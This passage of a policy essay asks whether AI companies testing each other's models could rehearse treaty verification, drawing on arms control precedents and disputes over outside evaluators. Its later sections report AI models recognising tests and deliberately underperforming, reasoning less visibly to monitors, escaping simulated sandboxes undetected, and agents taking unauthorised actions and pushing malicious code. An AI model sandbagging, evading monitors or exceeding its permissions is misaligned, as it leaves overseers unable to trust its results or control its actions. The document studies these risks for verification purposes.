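It is hard to say how much industry contributed to the rejection. The administration also worried about biodefence laboratories and was sceptical of several other arms control agreements at the time. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such agreements, argued in 2001 that the text protected confidential information well enough to impose no undue burden on the United States. But the companies' complaints supported the case for rejection, and there were few American trials to weigh against them.

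In 2004, three years too late to help the protocol, the think tank CSIS brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan detailed trial inspections. It hoped they could play the role the chemical industry had played a decade earlier. The lesson is to rehearse early with the hosts most likely to object, since an American company would learn little about its own risks from successful visits in Canada or Brazil. Even so, earlier trials in the United States might not have saved the protocol, because a sceptical government could still have rejected it.

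### Practising the dismantling of warheads

No treaty yet requires a country to dismantle its nuclear warheads in front of international inspectors. In 2007, Britain and Norway began to study how that might work. Inspectors would need to be confident that the object in the container was a warhead and that none of its nuclear material went missing during dismantlement. But they could not examine the warhead freely, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states from helping others get nuclear weapons.

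The UK government (2010) describes two lines of research on this problem. One was managed access to the buildings. The other was an information barrier, a device that measures the object, compares the result with agreed criteria and displays only a pass or a fail. The sealed computer proposed for testing AI models would work similarly. In both cases, each side has to trust the machine because the inspectors don't see the underlying data.

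In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Britain and Norway swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear state dismantling a weapon, and Britain played the inspector. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for plutonium. The swap was a simple way to teach each side what the other worries about, and two AI developers could easily copy it.

A larger group continued this work with two exercises called NuDiVe, in 2019 and 2022. France and Germany sponsored them, and a research centre in Jülich, Germany, hosted them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* describes how participants split into a host team and an inspection team, then tracked simulated nuclear material through the dismantling process in a radiation laboratory. Working with real equipment revealed difficulties that a desk study would have missed, such as managing time. One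 participant, Elaine Kanasewich, served on the host team and led the inspectors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative helps to lead the 25-country partnership behind the exercises, so its praise for them is weak evidence, but these details are useful.

The exercises showed that a cooperative host and a cooperative inspector can complete the procedure, but they used no real warhead, and apparently nobody had much reason to cheat. No treaty has followed. In 2024, Brazil and Norway were developing a proposal for a United Nations group of experts to preserve and extend the lessons of nearly two decades of research, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024).

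This may still lead to working verification. The seismologists worked for 18 years before the test ban negotiations opened. But people with experience retire during a long wait, and someone who was 45 during the 2009 exercise is now 62. A new group of experts could preserve the documents and train successors, whereas two AI companies would probably not keep a team together that long without a commercial reason.

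### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

Familiarity between experts might help even where nobody is rehearsing an inspection. A possible example is permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States had an interest in other nuclear states using them, since a Soviet weapon that was stolen or used without authorisation could have killed Americans.

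According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and earlier contact between the two sides was an important reason the cooperation worked. A lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it. The commentary therefore recommends some engagement with Chinese AI experts now.

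The comparison covers only three countries, and they differed in other ways. American officials feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could have raised the overall risk. Pakistan also counts as a non-nuclear state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so helping it with its weapons raised a legal problem that did not arise with the Soviet Union. Better relations may also have led to the contact between experts, because governments that already want to cooperate let their experts meet. Some of what is credited to the meetings may therefore be due to those better relations.

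Sharing a lock is also much easier than accepting an inspection, because the recipient gains some safety without having to show anyone its weapons. At most, the RAND case suggests that early contact makes later technical help more likely. It is weak evidence that contact would make either side more willing to admit inspectors.

### American and Russian weapons laboratories

The 1988 experiment helped to start contacts between American and Soviet weapons scientists, which grew into a large programme after the Soviet Union collapsed. From 1994, staff from American and Russian laboratories worked together to protect plutonium and highly enriched uranium at Russian sites with better fences, detectors and accounting. Official talks on the subject had moved slowly, and the laboratories started work sooner at some sites because their scientists could agree on practical steps directly.

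Russian laboratories were letting foreigners into some of the most secret places in the country, and it must have helped that some of the people involved already knew each other from measuring each other's bombs. But Russia was also short of money, the United States was paying, and both governments feared that terrorists or smugglers would get hold of the material. We can't tell how far the scientists would have got without those incentives.

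The cooperation lasted about twenty years. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, relations between the governments broke down, and late that year Russian officials told the Americans that most of the joint work on securing nuclear material in Russia would end. In October 2016 Russia also suspended an agreement on nuclear research. Many of the scientists on both sides still knew and respected each other. Their friendships had helped speed up work that both governments wanted, but could not keep it going once a government wanted it to stop.

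The improvements to Russian sites remained after the visits ended, although Russia then had to maintain them alone. Similarly, if American and Chinese AI developers learned from each other better ways to secure or test their models, they would keep that knowledge after a political break, but they could suddenly lose the access needed for verification.

### What can so few cases support?

The table compares these cases with the 1988 experiment. "Draft text" means negotiators had at least a working draft of the agreement or its verification rules during the exercise.

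| Case | Draft text in hand? | Who led it? | Real or simulated object? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet explosions, 1988 | Yes, a signed treaty awaiting new verification rules | States | Real bombs | Tested method entered the 1990 protocol |
| Seismic trials, 1984–2000 | Not at first, but yes during the third trial | States, through scientific institutes | Real stations, mostly natural earthquakes | Network operates, but treaty not in force as of 2021 |
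| Chemical trial inspections, from the late 1980s | Yes | States, with some companies as hosts | Real plants | Convention in force since 1997, with routine inspections |
| Biological trial visits, 1990s | Yes, in the later years | States | Real facilities | United States rejected the protocol in 2001 |
| UK-Norway Initiative, from 2007 | No | States | Mock warhead | No treaty |
| NuDiVe, 2019 and 2022 | No | States, with a private foundation's help | Simulated nuclear material | No treaty |
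| Sharing of weapon locks | No | States | Real technology | Shared with the Soviet Union, hindered with China and Pakistan |
| US-Russian laboratory work, 1994 to mid-2010s | No | State laboratories | Real nuclear material | Better security at Russian sites, then Russia ended most of it |

Only the first six are rehearsals of verification. Three of them led to a working system, and negotiators had a draft text by the end of those three and one other. The link between having a draft and success could easily be luck, since three successes picked at random from the six would all fall among the four cases with a draft about 20% of the time. That link is weaker still if the seismic trials count as having no draft, because there was none when they started in 1984. The six cases are also not really independent, since the two warhead projects tackled the same problem and neither had a treaty to feed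 into.

The table also cannot separate the effect of a draft from the effect of a real object, because every exercise with a draft used real bombs, stations or buildings, and both exercises without one used a simulation. Political will may explain both the drafts and the use of real objects. Governments that expect a treaty write drafts, open sensitive sites and pay for trials, and they are also more likely to conclude the treaty. In that case, the rehearsals could have been signs of success without doing much to cause it.

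The biological case goes against the pattern. It had a draft and real facilities and still failed, so those two advantages are not enough. The seismic case shows that useful rehearsals can begin before there is a draft. The cases better support a narrower conclusion, that when governments built a verification system, they reused a lot of what they had practised, including a yield measurement, a data centre's software and a list of stations. There is therefore fairly good evidence that rehearsals help to shape verification, but poor evidence that they bring about an agreement.

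Even this list probably makes rehearsals look more successful than they were. Exercises that governments kept secret or abandoned halfway are much less likely to leave a public history, and the people who write the histories often took part in the exercises. A proper count would need a list of every verification exercise that governments planned, whatever became of it, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

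If an American and a Chinese company tested each other's models today, the exercise would be privately led and would involve real systems, but there would be no draft agreement to work from. None of the exercises in the table had that combination. The closest precedent is the private seismic project of 1986, which used real instruments and had no official American role, but its organisers knew what kind of treaty they wanted to verify.

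## Do company tests differ too much from state inspection to transfer?

Governments led every rehearsal that produced working verification. Both sides of a cross-test would be companies, and a sceptic can argue that this removes nearly everything that makes inspection difficult.

In the imaginary company test of 2026, the host chose which model to show and could have ended the visit at any time. If the visitors had found a dangerous ability, the host would have decided for itself what to do about it. Under the treaty of 2031, the same finding could take a product off the market and lead one government to accuse the other of violating the treaty. The company would then have a reason to hide what its model can do, and its government might help. Some of the systems that matter most might belong to an army or an intelligence service, and no company can invite visitors to examine those.

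Even Dong, who wants the two countries to start early, points out that arms control regimes were designed for states that might evade them, and thinks AI verification must be just as adversarial.

Practice with a willing host could also teach bad habits. When OpenAI tested Claude in 2025, its staff apparently assumed that Anthropic's API was serving the right model. That assumption is reasonable between partners, but it would make an inspector easy to fool. Suppose a team can detect a banned ability in 95% of the models that have it, as long as the host is willing. If half of real violators swap in a model without the ability, and the team never checks for a swap, it will catch only about 48% of violators. A team that had practised only with willing hosts would still expect to catch 95%.

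Company tests, unlike state inspection, depend on the developer's consent, even when the tester is from a friendly country. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). American reviews also depend on the developer's agreement. The Next Web reports that a mandatory 90-day review of new models became a voluntary 30-day one. British and American testers therefore have little experience examining a model against its developer's wishes.

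### The dispute over what outside evaluators may publish

Recent talks between AI companies and outside evaluators show how a host behaves when it has something to lose. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

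The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two AI companies at once. Another person told Reuters that evaluators may need some of the information that companies most want to protect in order to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises both companies' milder accounts. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve a new firm's reports until the firm is familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports and said it usually cuts confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.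 According to Reuters' sources, both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

The replies leave much of the story unrefuted. Anthropic's exception for new firms would presumably apply to a Chinese developer, since it would be almost entirely new as an evaluator.

In August, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, another independent group, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had taken unauthorised actions against Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes the conditions of the investigation. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand records of what the agents did. OpenAI could remove non-public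 information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after the company commented. They said that, apart from exclusions they had marked, they had left out nothing that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI had exercised tighter control earlier in the year. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

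That investigation was closer to an inspection than any cross-test so far, because something had gone wrong and the host had reason to be embarrassed. The host still cooperated, and the investigators praised the access they got.

Since then, the companies have agreed more detailed terms. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. One of them, the non-profit Transluce, set out the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves each one, decides on any request for further access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's own staff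 use.

Sam Altman promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that the pilot's access is not comparable to what Altman promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also thinks OpenAI fell short of the promise, but welcomes the programme because nobody forced the company to do it.

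These evaluators sell no rival model, yet OpenAI kept a say over who came in, what they saw and what they could publish. A competitor would probably get worse terms, since it could immediately use any trade secret its staff saw. Foreign inspectors could not do their job on terms like these, because a violator would refuse the requests most likely to expose the violation. If a treaty banned possessing a dangerous model, the rule about internal models would also keep inspectors from reporting on some of the models that mattered most.

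The comparison is slightly unfair to the companies, because treaty inspectors report to governments first and may never publish anything. The Transluce agreement already gives the public a redacted version of the findings and gives the full version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A treaty could use the same division, but the full findings would have to go to someone outside the host's organisation.

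### Which procedures would work against a hostile host?

Procedures differ in how much they rely on the host's honesty, so each needs a separate check of whether it would still work if the host were trying to deceive the visitors.

A test format would transfer to state inspection. It fixes the tasks, the number of attempts, what counts as success and the software around the model, which can affect its performance. OpenAI recommends that evaluators also specify the claim a test was designed to support, which is close to the checkable claims that treaty negotiators need. Two hostile governments could use such a format as easily as two friendly companies. But a host could still supply the wrong model, or one that behaves better when it recognises a test, so it would be less safe to carry over the confidence that testers have learned to place in a score.

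Government secrecy may be a bigger obstacle to a shared format than the host's motives. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for hacking ability, because a published threshold could reveal something about American cyber operations, as Asia Society explains. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House would show its framework for evaluating advanced models only to the companies taking part, which left even allies outside the process unsure what it contained. Washington is unlikely to give Beijing a test that it keeps from its allies. A format that companies developed together and published might therefore be one of the few that both governments could read.

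Secure access should also transfer well, because sealed rooms, shared computers and limits on what visitors carry out are already designed on the assumption that someone might steal. A competitor's engineers want the host's secrets and would know how to use them, so they are a more realistic stand-in for a foreign inspector than a friendly government institute would be.

Still, a state can learn more than a company from the same information. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, warns that AI systems could combine harmless-looking compliance records with satellite images, hiring and power use to work out how fast a developer is progressing. An inspecting state could also store the records and analyse them years later with better tools. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers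 have measured such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach works against a determined state. A room that protected secrets from a rival company for two weeks might not be secure enough for treaty inspections.

Keeping a record of requests and refusals takes almost no goodwill. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Treaty inspectors could copy this practice directly. If a host refused to show the logs for one particular week, the refusal would itself be evidence of a violation, but only weak evidence, because honest hosts have secrets too.

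Rules about redactions transfer less completely. Another of OpenAI's four evaluators, Apollo Research, has said that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". That is a good rule for inspections too, but a dishonest host would call every damaging fact confidential, so someone has to decide whether it really is. Transluce can take such a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee. An American inspector who accused a Chinese company would not accept an appeal to that company's board, so a treaty could keep the stages of the appeal but would need a different judge.

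One of Apollo's terms would fail with a hostile host. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This protects a cooperative company from having unconfirmed staff remarks published. But inspectors interview staff partly to learn what their employer would never confirm, so they would need almost the opposite rule.

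Procedures also don't settle how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963, Daley recalls, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and the ban they signed later that year left out underground tests. Company testers could tell two governments that a method catches 80% of violations, but the governments would still have to decide whether 80% is enough.

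### Who would hold the experience in 2031?

People who test a rival's model in 2026 may no longer work for the same company five years later. With an invented turnover rate of 15% a year, 44% of the original team would remain after five years, and with a rate of 25%, 24% would. Even at the lower rate, a ten-person team would have four or five people left who remembered the exercise.

Some turnover would help, because a tester who moves from an AI developer to a government agency takes the experience to where an agreement would need it. But the move can be politically difficult. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing body. According to Asia Society, he was removed because of his past work for Anthropic. The Commerce Department then chose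 Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time, so his removal may not be representative of how other companies' former staff or later governments would fare. Still, a tester who had spent weeks with a Chinese developer could face more suspicion than Burns did.

Security clearances would be another barrier. A company tester without one could not see a classified threshold for hacking ability, let alone inspect a military model. The scientists who measured each other's bombs in 1988 came from their countries' weapons programmes, so they were already used to handling military secrets.

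The nearest American equivalent is in the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons. Since April 2024, it and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a Top Secret environment. Asia Society describes them as the only parts of the US government that have regularly run classified evaluations of advanced models. They have also worked with Anthropic on software that detects dangerous nuclear requests. If a treaty covered secret systems, their staff would be better prepared than most company testers, although their experience comes from working with a willing American company.

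The objection about personnel is much weaker for hosts. Governments would sign an agreement, but Daley expects AI laboratories, cloud providers, chip makers, and export-control and intelligence agencies to carry out much of it. Inspectors would therefore visit many of the companies that might test each other's models today. Staff who had prepared a room for a rival, decided which files to lock away and answered awkward requests could use those skills with a state inspector without changing jobs. If they left, the company would have a commercial reason to keep their notes and train replacements. Cross-testing is probably better preparation for hosting inspections than for carrying them out.

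Independent evaluators could gain some of the experience that treaty inspectors would need. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that a team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking at training and internal use as well as finished models. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders often used to see only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Evaluators who have examined a developer's training records know more about a treaty inspector's work than those who have only sent questions to an API.

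These groups can also supply only limited experience. A ban on working inside two companies at once would leave each group with less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its protocols, which may also slow people's movement between companies. None of OpenAI's four evaluators is Chinese, so their work would give Beijing no trained people of its own.

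Public bodies would be more dependable. Tech Policy Press argues that there is no real enforcement if the only experts who can audit AI systems work for the companies being regulated. In its proposals for slowing automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on technical capacity for verification. Institutes lose staff too, but they can recruit for the job, arrange clearances and keep records that companies have no reason to keep.

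### Are the American and Chinese agencies ready?

Neither country has an agency that could use the lessons of a cross-test to build an inspectorate. Asia Society calls this problem an expertise-authority gap, in which the bodies that know how to test advanced models have little power and the powerful bodies know less about testing.

CAISI has the most expertise in the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models, but these arrangements are voluntary, and CAISI can only make recommendations. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while they put the new executive order into effect. The National Security Agency has much more influence and knows a lot about hacking, but it is an intelligence agency, so a Chinese host would have obvious reasons to keep its staff out. The State Department's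 arms control bureau would be a natural place for treaty talks, though it works mainly on strategic weapons and military risk.

China's expertise is also scattered. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions. It does not test models itself, though several of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for American testers. The Cyberspace Administration of China can require security assessments from developers of large language models, but it is mainly responsible for online content, algorithms and data. The Foreign Ministry would represent China in talks but cannot direct the agencies that manage the industry.

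The two sides do have a possible starting point for joint tests. A Chinese government framework, revised in September 2025, grades AI risks by severity and covers loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. American and Chinese testers could compare it with their own categories before designing a joint test. Asia Society thinks official talks might also push China to concentrate model testing in fewer institutions with more power.

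That would take time, and American institutions change with elections. The 2024 Geneva channel and the State Department post that helped to run it both ended after the last change of administration. By 2031 the United States will have a different president, who may reorganise the testing bodies again. The agency that was supposed to learn from a company could easily be remade several times while that company is still operating.

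These gaps make the personnel objection stronger today than it would be once two inspectorates existed. They are also a reason to practise elsewhere in the meantime, provided someone records the lessons for an agency to use later.

### Does familiarity between companies reach governments?

An inspector can use knowledge of the other side without trusting that side. Suppose an American tester learns in 2026 that a Chinese developer keeps one log of model versions for its engineers and another for its customers. If the tester records this in a two-page memo, a government inspector in 2031 would know which log to request without ever having met anyone at the company. The memo might be out of date by then, but so might a memo of the same age from a state inspection.

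Trust is harder to pass on and less useful. A government will not drop a demand for evidence because two engineers from rival companies trust each other, and an inspector who trusted the host too much might look less carefully. Personal ties could help when a finding is ambiguous. Someone who knows the host's engineers could call them, learn that a logging system was faulty, and prevent an accusation. This would work only if the government considering the accusation listened to the person who called.

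There is little sign that contacts among AI experts have had this effect so far. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, cites a count of 12 unofficial expert dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. He asked two groups to rate 12 topics for official talks. Seven former US officials who had negotiated with China thought talks were more likely than not to be productive on only two topics. Six people involved in the unofficial AI dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Perhaps the dialogues build a confidence that does not spread to officials, or perhaps former officials have seen more talks fail. The groups were tiny and came largely through Kimmel's own contacts, so the survey is only weak evidence of a gap between officials and dialogue participants.

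Asia Society finds that US officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended. Scholars have better access to the Chinese government than company testers do. The Foreign Ministry relies on outside experts, including those at a Tsinghua University institute whose founding dean, Xue Lan, also chairs a national committee on AI governance. A cross-test that left out these scholars might build good relations between two engineering teams without the Chinese government noticing.

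Official channels can fail as well. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. In 2022, China suspended several military, law-enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. If governments suspend talks between their own officials during a dispute, they are unlikely to keep a channel open for two companies.

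### Are Chinese companies closer to their state?

Some of these doubts might apply less to China, where companies and the state have closer formal ties. Generative AI services must register with the Cyberspace Administration before the public can use them, and military science groups follow commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users. Whatever a Chinese tester learned at an American company could therefore reach officials quickly, while an American tester might tell nobody outside their own company. On this view, a cross-test would rehearse verification only for the Chinese government.

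The argument is plausible for information in general, but weaker for verification. Knowledge that reached a Chinese military office would not necessarily reach the diplomats who negotiate a treaty or the people who would inspect an American data centre. Chinese companies also have their own interests, and Asia Society reports that some resisted early government efforts to list their valuable data. On model testing, the American government seems to work more closely with its companies than the Chinese government does. CAISI's testers have worked deeply inside American laboratories, and there appears to be no Chinese equivalent. Chinese officials can see this cooperation, and it may reinforce their belief that American laboratories are becoming part of the security state.

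If American companies believe the argument, they will treat a Chinese tester as a possible state inspector, or a spy. That would make hosting a more realistic rehearsal, because the security staff would prepare for the threat they would face under a treaty. But the companies would also offer less access, so the testers would learn less. Chinese hosts might reason the same way about anyone who had worked with CAISI.

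A joint test between US and Chinese companies would be hard to run without government involvement. In mid-2026 the US government used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, partly because it feared that foreign adversaries would get around the model's safeguards. Under an order like that, Anthropic would need the government's permission to let Chinese engineers test the model, and officials would have to decide what the engineers could see. Even if they refused the request, the officials would get some practice in the state's side of an inspection.

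### Which differences could an exercise remove?

Two companies could remove some of the differences by designing a harder test, but others would remain because only a government can open a military system to inspectors or require a company to admit them. The table sorts the main differences into these two groups.

| How a company test differs from an inspection | Could the companies change this themselves? | What would still need a state |
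|---|---|---|
| The host has nothing to hide | Largely: it could conceal a practice violation | A host with real losses at stake and a government's help |
| Testers assume they have the right model | Largely: they could demand evidence | Access to data centres that the host wants to keep closed |
| The host controls what testers report | Yes: both could accept a neutral referee | A ruling that binds governments |
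| The host chooses the models | Partly: testers could pick from its full list | Power to search for models missing from the list |
| The host can end the visit | Partly: a contract could penalise this | A duty that the host cannot escape by paying |
| Testers lack clearances | No | Cleared staff, or a government's permission |
| Secret and military systems stay closed | No | A government decision to open them |
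| A bad result brings no accusation or penalty | Barely: a contract could attach a fee | Agreed consequences between states |

Some entries in the last column need a government but not a treaty. Two governments could agree to a single exercise, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their test sites in 1988. They could lend cleared staff to a joint test or let visitors examine one unimportant military model. The governments could not use such an exercise to rehearse the duty to admit an inspector whom the host wants to keep out, because either government could still call it off.

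## Can test results show that a party is complying?

Even if inspectors are allowed to enter, the host can't send them home, and the company must let them test every model it has declared, the inspectors still have to turn test scores into a finding strong enough for one government to accuse another of violating the agreement.

### How often would 400 trials mislead an inspector?

Imagine that the treaty forbids models that complete more than 5% of a large set of dangerous tasks. The inspector draws 400 tasks at random, gives the model one attempt at each, and alleges a breach if it succeeds 21 times or more. (Twenty successes would be exactly 5%.)

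If the trials are independent and the model's true success rate is p, the probability of exactly k successes is:

P(k) = C(400, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(400 − k)

Here C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 400. The chance of an accusation is the sum of P(k) for every k from 21 to 400.

The inspector would wrongly allege a breach 1.05% of the time for a compliant model with a true rate of 3%, and would miss a breach 1.29% of the time for a model with a true rate of 8%. These error rates are low for one test, but a treaty would involve many. If inspectors tested 100 compliant models with a 3% rate, there would be a 65% chance of at least one false accusation. Repeating the whole test before accusing anyone would cut the risk for each 3% model from about 1 in 96 to about 1 in 9,000, while raising the chance of missing an 8% model to only 2.6%.

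Repeating the test helps much less when a model is close to the limit. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% complies, yet the inspector would accuse it 44% of the time after one test and 19% of the time after two. If the inspector required 32 successes before making an accusation, the risk for the 5% model would fall below 1%, but 47% of the 8% models would pass. To distinguish a 5% model from a 6% model as reliably as 400 trials distinguish 3% from 8%, the inspector would need roughly 11,000 trials. Negotiators might do better to treat a score near the limit as grounds for more testing and reserve accusations for scores well above it.

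All these figures assume that a model's results on different tasks are independent. In practice, a model that has learned one technique will probably complete most of the tasks that depend on it. In an extreme case, the 400 tasks might form 40 groups of ten, with the model completing either all of a group or none of it. The inspector then has only 40 independent results, and chance success on three groups is enough for an accusation.

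| True success rate | Does the model comply? | Chance of accusation, 400 independent tasks | Chance of accusation, 40 groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Yes | 1% | 12% |
| 5% | Yes, barely | 44% | 32% |
| 6% | No | 77% | 43% |
| 8% | No | 99% | 63% |

Real task sets would fall between the last two columns. Giving the model ten attempts at each of 40 tasks can cause the same problem, because repeated attempts improve an estimate across the whole set much less than new and different tasks would.

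### What if the model recognises the test?

Now suppose the 8% model recognises every test and behaves like a 3% model during it. The inspector will accuse it 1.05% of the time, as often as a model that really has a 3% rate.

More trials make this worse. With 4,000 trials and the same 5% limit, the chance of an accusation falls below one in a billion. The larger sample measures the model's behavior in tests more precisely, but the treaty covers what the model can do outside them.

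If the model recognises only a fraction q of the trials, its average score will be:

measured rate = 3% × q + 8% × (1 − q)

This drops below 5% once q, the share of trials the model recognises, is above 60%. Below that threshold, a large enough sample will expose the model, but above it, each extra trial makes the inspector more confident in the wrong answer.

A model might deliberately underperform on a test on its own, or because the host instructed or trained it to. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, but it had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. This is fairly reassuring for a developer testing its own model in good faith, but much less so for a treaty inspector, because a host that is breaking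 the rules has a strong incentive to tell its model to underperform.

Newer models often consider whether they are in a test. In a test the institute ran before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered this in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). If every such thought made a model behave as in the example, an 8% model would score 3.2%. But a model can wonder whether it is in a test without concluding that it is, and can reach that conclusion without changing its behavior. The 96% figure therefore shows that such thoughts are common in at least one setting, but not how much they distort scores.

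Developers don't know how large the effect is either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

The uncertainty has already affected how experts interpret a real result. In October 2026 Anthropic and the institute each published an analysis of a model's misconduct during a hacking test, and both found far less of it in newer models. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute could not rule out that the newer models were being cautious because they recognised the evaluation. The explanation remained uncertain even though the two organisations were cooperating and had detailed records. A host accused of breaking a treaty would insist on the explanation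 that suited it, and inspectors might be unable to disprove that explanation.

### Are models becoming harder to monitor?

One way to find out whether a model recognised a test is to read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Inspectors could also check its actions for signs that it was holding back. Both methods depend on what AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls monitorability, the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. (AISI is the UK institute.)

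Since May 2026, the institute has tracked the properties that monitorability depends on in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The institute measured this with mathematics questions that models had to answer without showing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best model solved problems that would take about six. A model that can reason this much without writing could presumably also work out that it is in a test and leave no written evidence of this for an inspector.

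Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute found this only under explicit instructions and did not report how often it happens in ordinary use.

A third experiment tested monitors that had access only to a model's actions. The institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The institute also used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

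Google DeepMind also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. These reports make it less likely that the trend is a quirk of the British tests, and they are more credible because a developer gains little by admitting that its own model has become harder to monitor.

The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Treaty inspectors could still treat a suspicious passage in the model's reasoning as good evidence that it had recognised the test. A clean transcript would be weaker evidence each year that it had not.

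### When a weak test produces a low score

A model can also score badly because the testers test it poorly. They may give it poor tools, too little time or confusing instructions, or they may lack the skill of an attacker who has used it for months. A model that fails a task in a test may therefore still be able to do it, whereas one that succeeds has shown that it can, at least under the test's conditions.

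Suppose the 8% model isn't holding back, but the inspector's software elicits only half of its ability. The model will score about 4%, and the inspector will accuse it only 13% of the time. As with test recognition, more trials would make the 4% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true 8%.

Easy tasks cause the opposite problem. If a model completes nearly all of them, testers learn that it can do at least what the test requires, but not how much more. METR (2026) had this problem in June, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities. It could not do so, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement drew on past trends and a little extra information from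 Anthropic.

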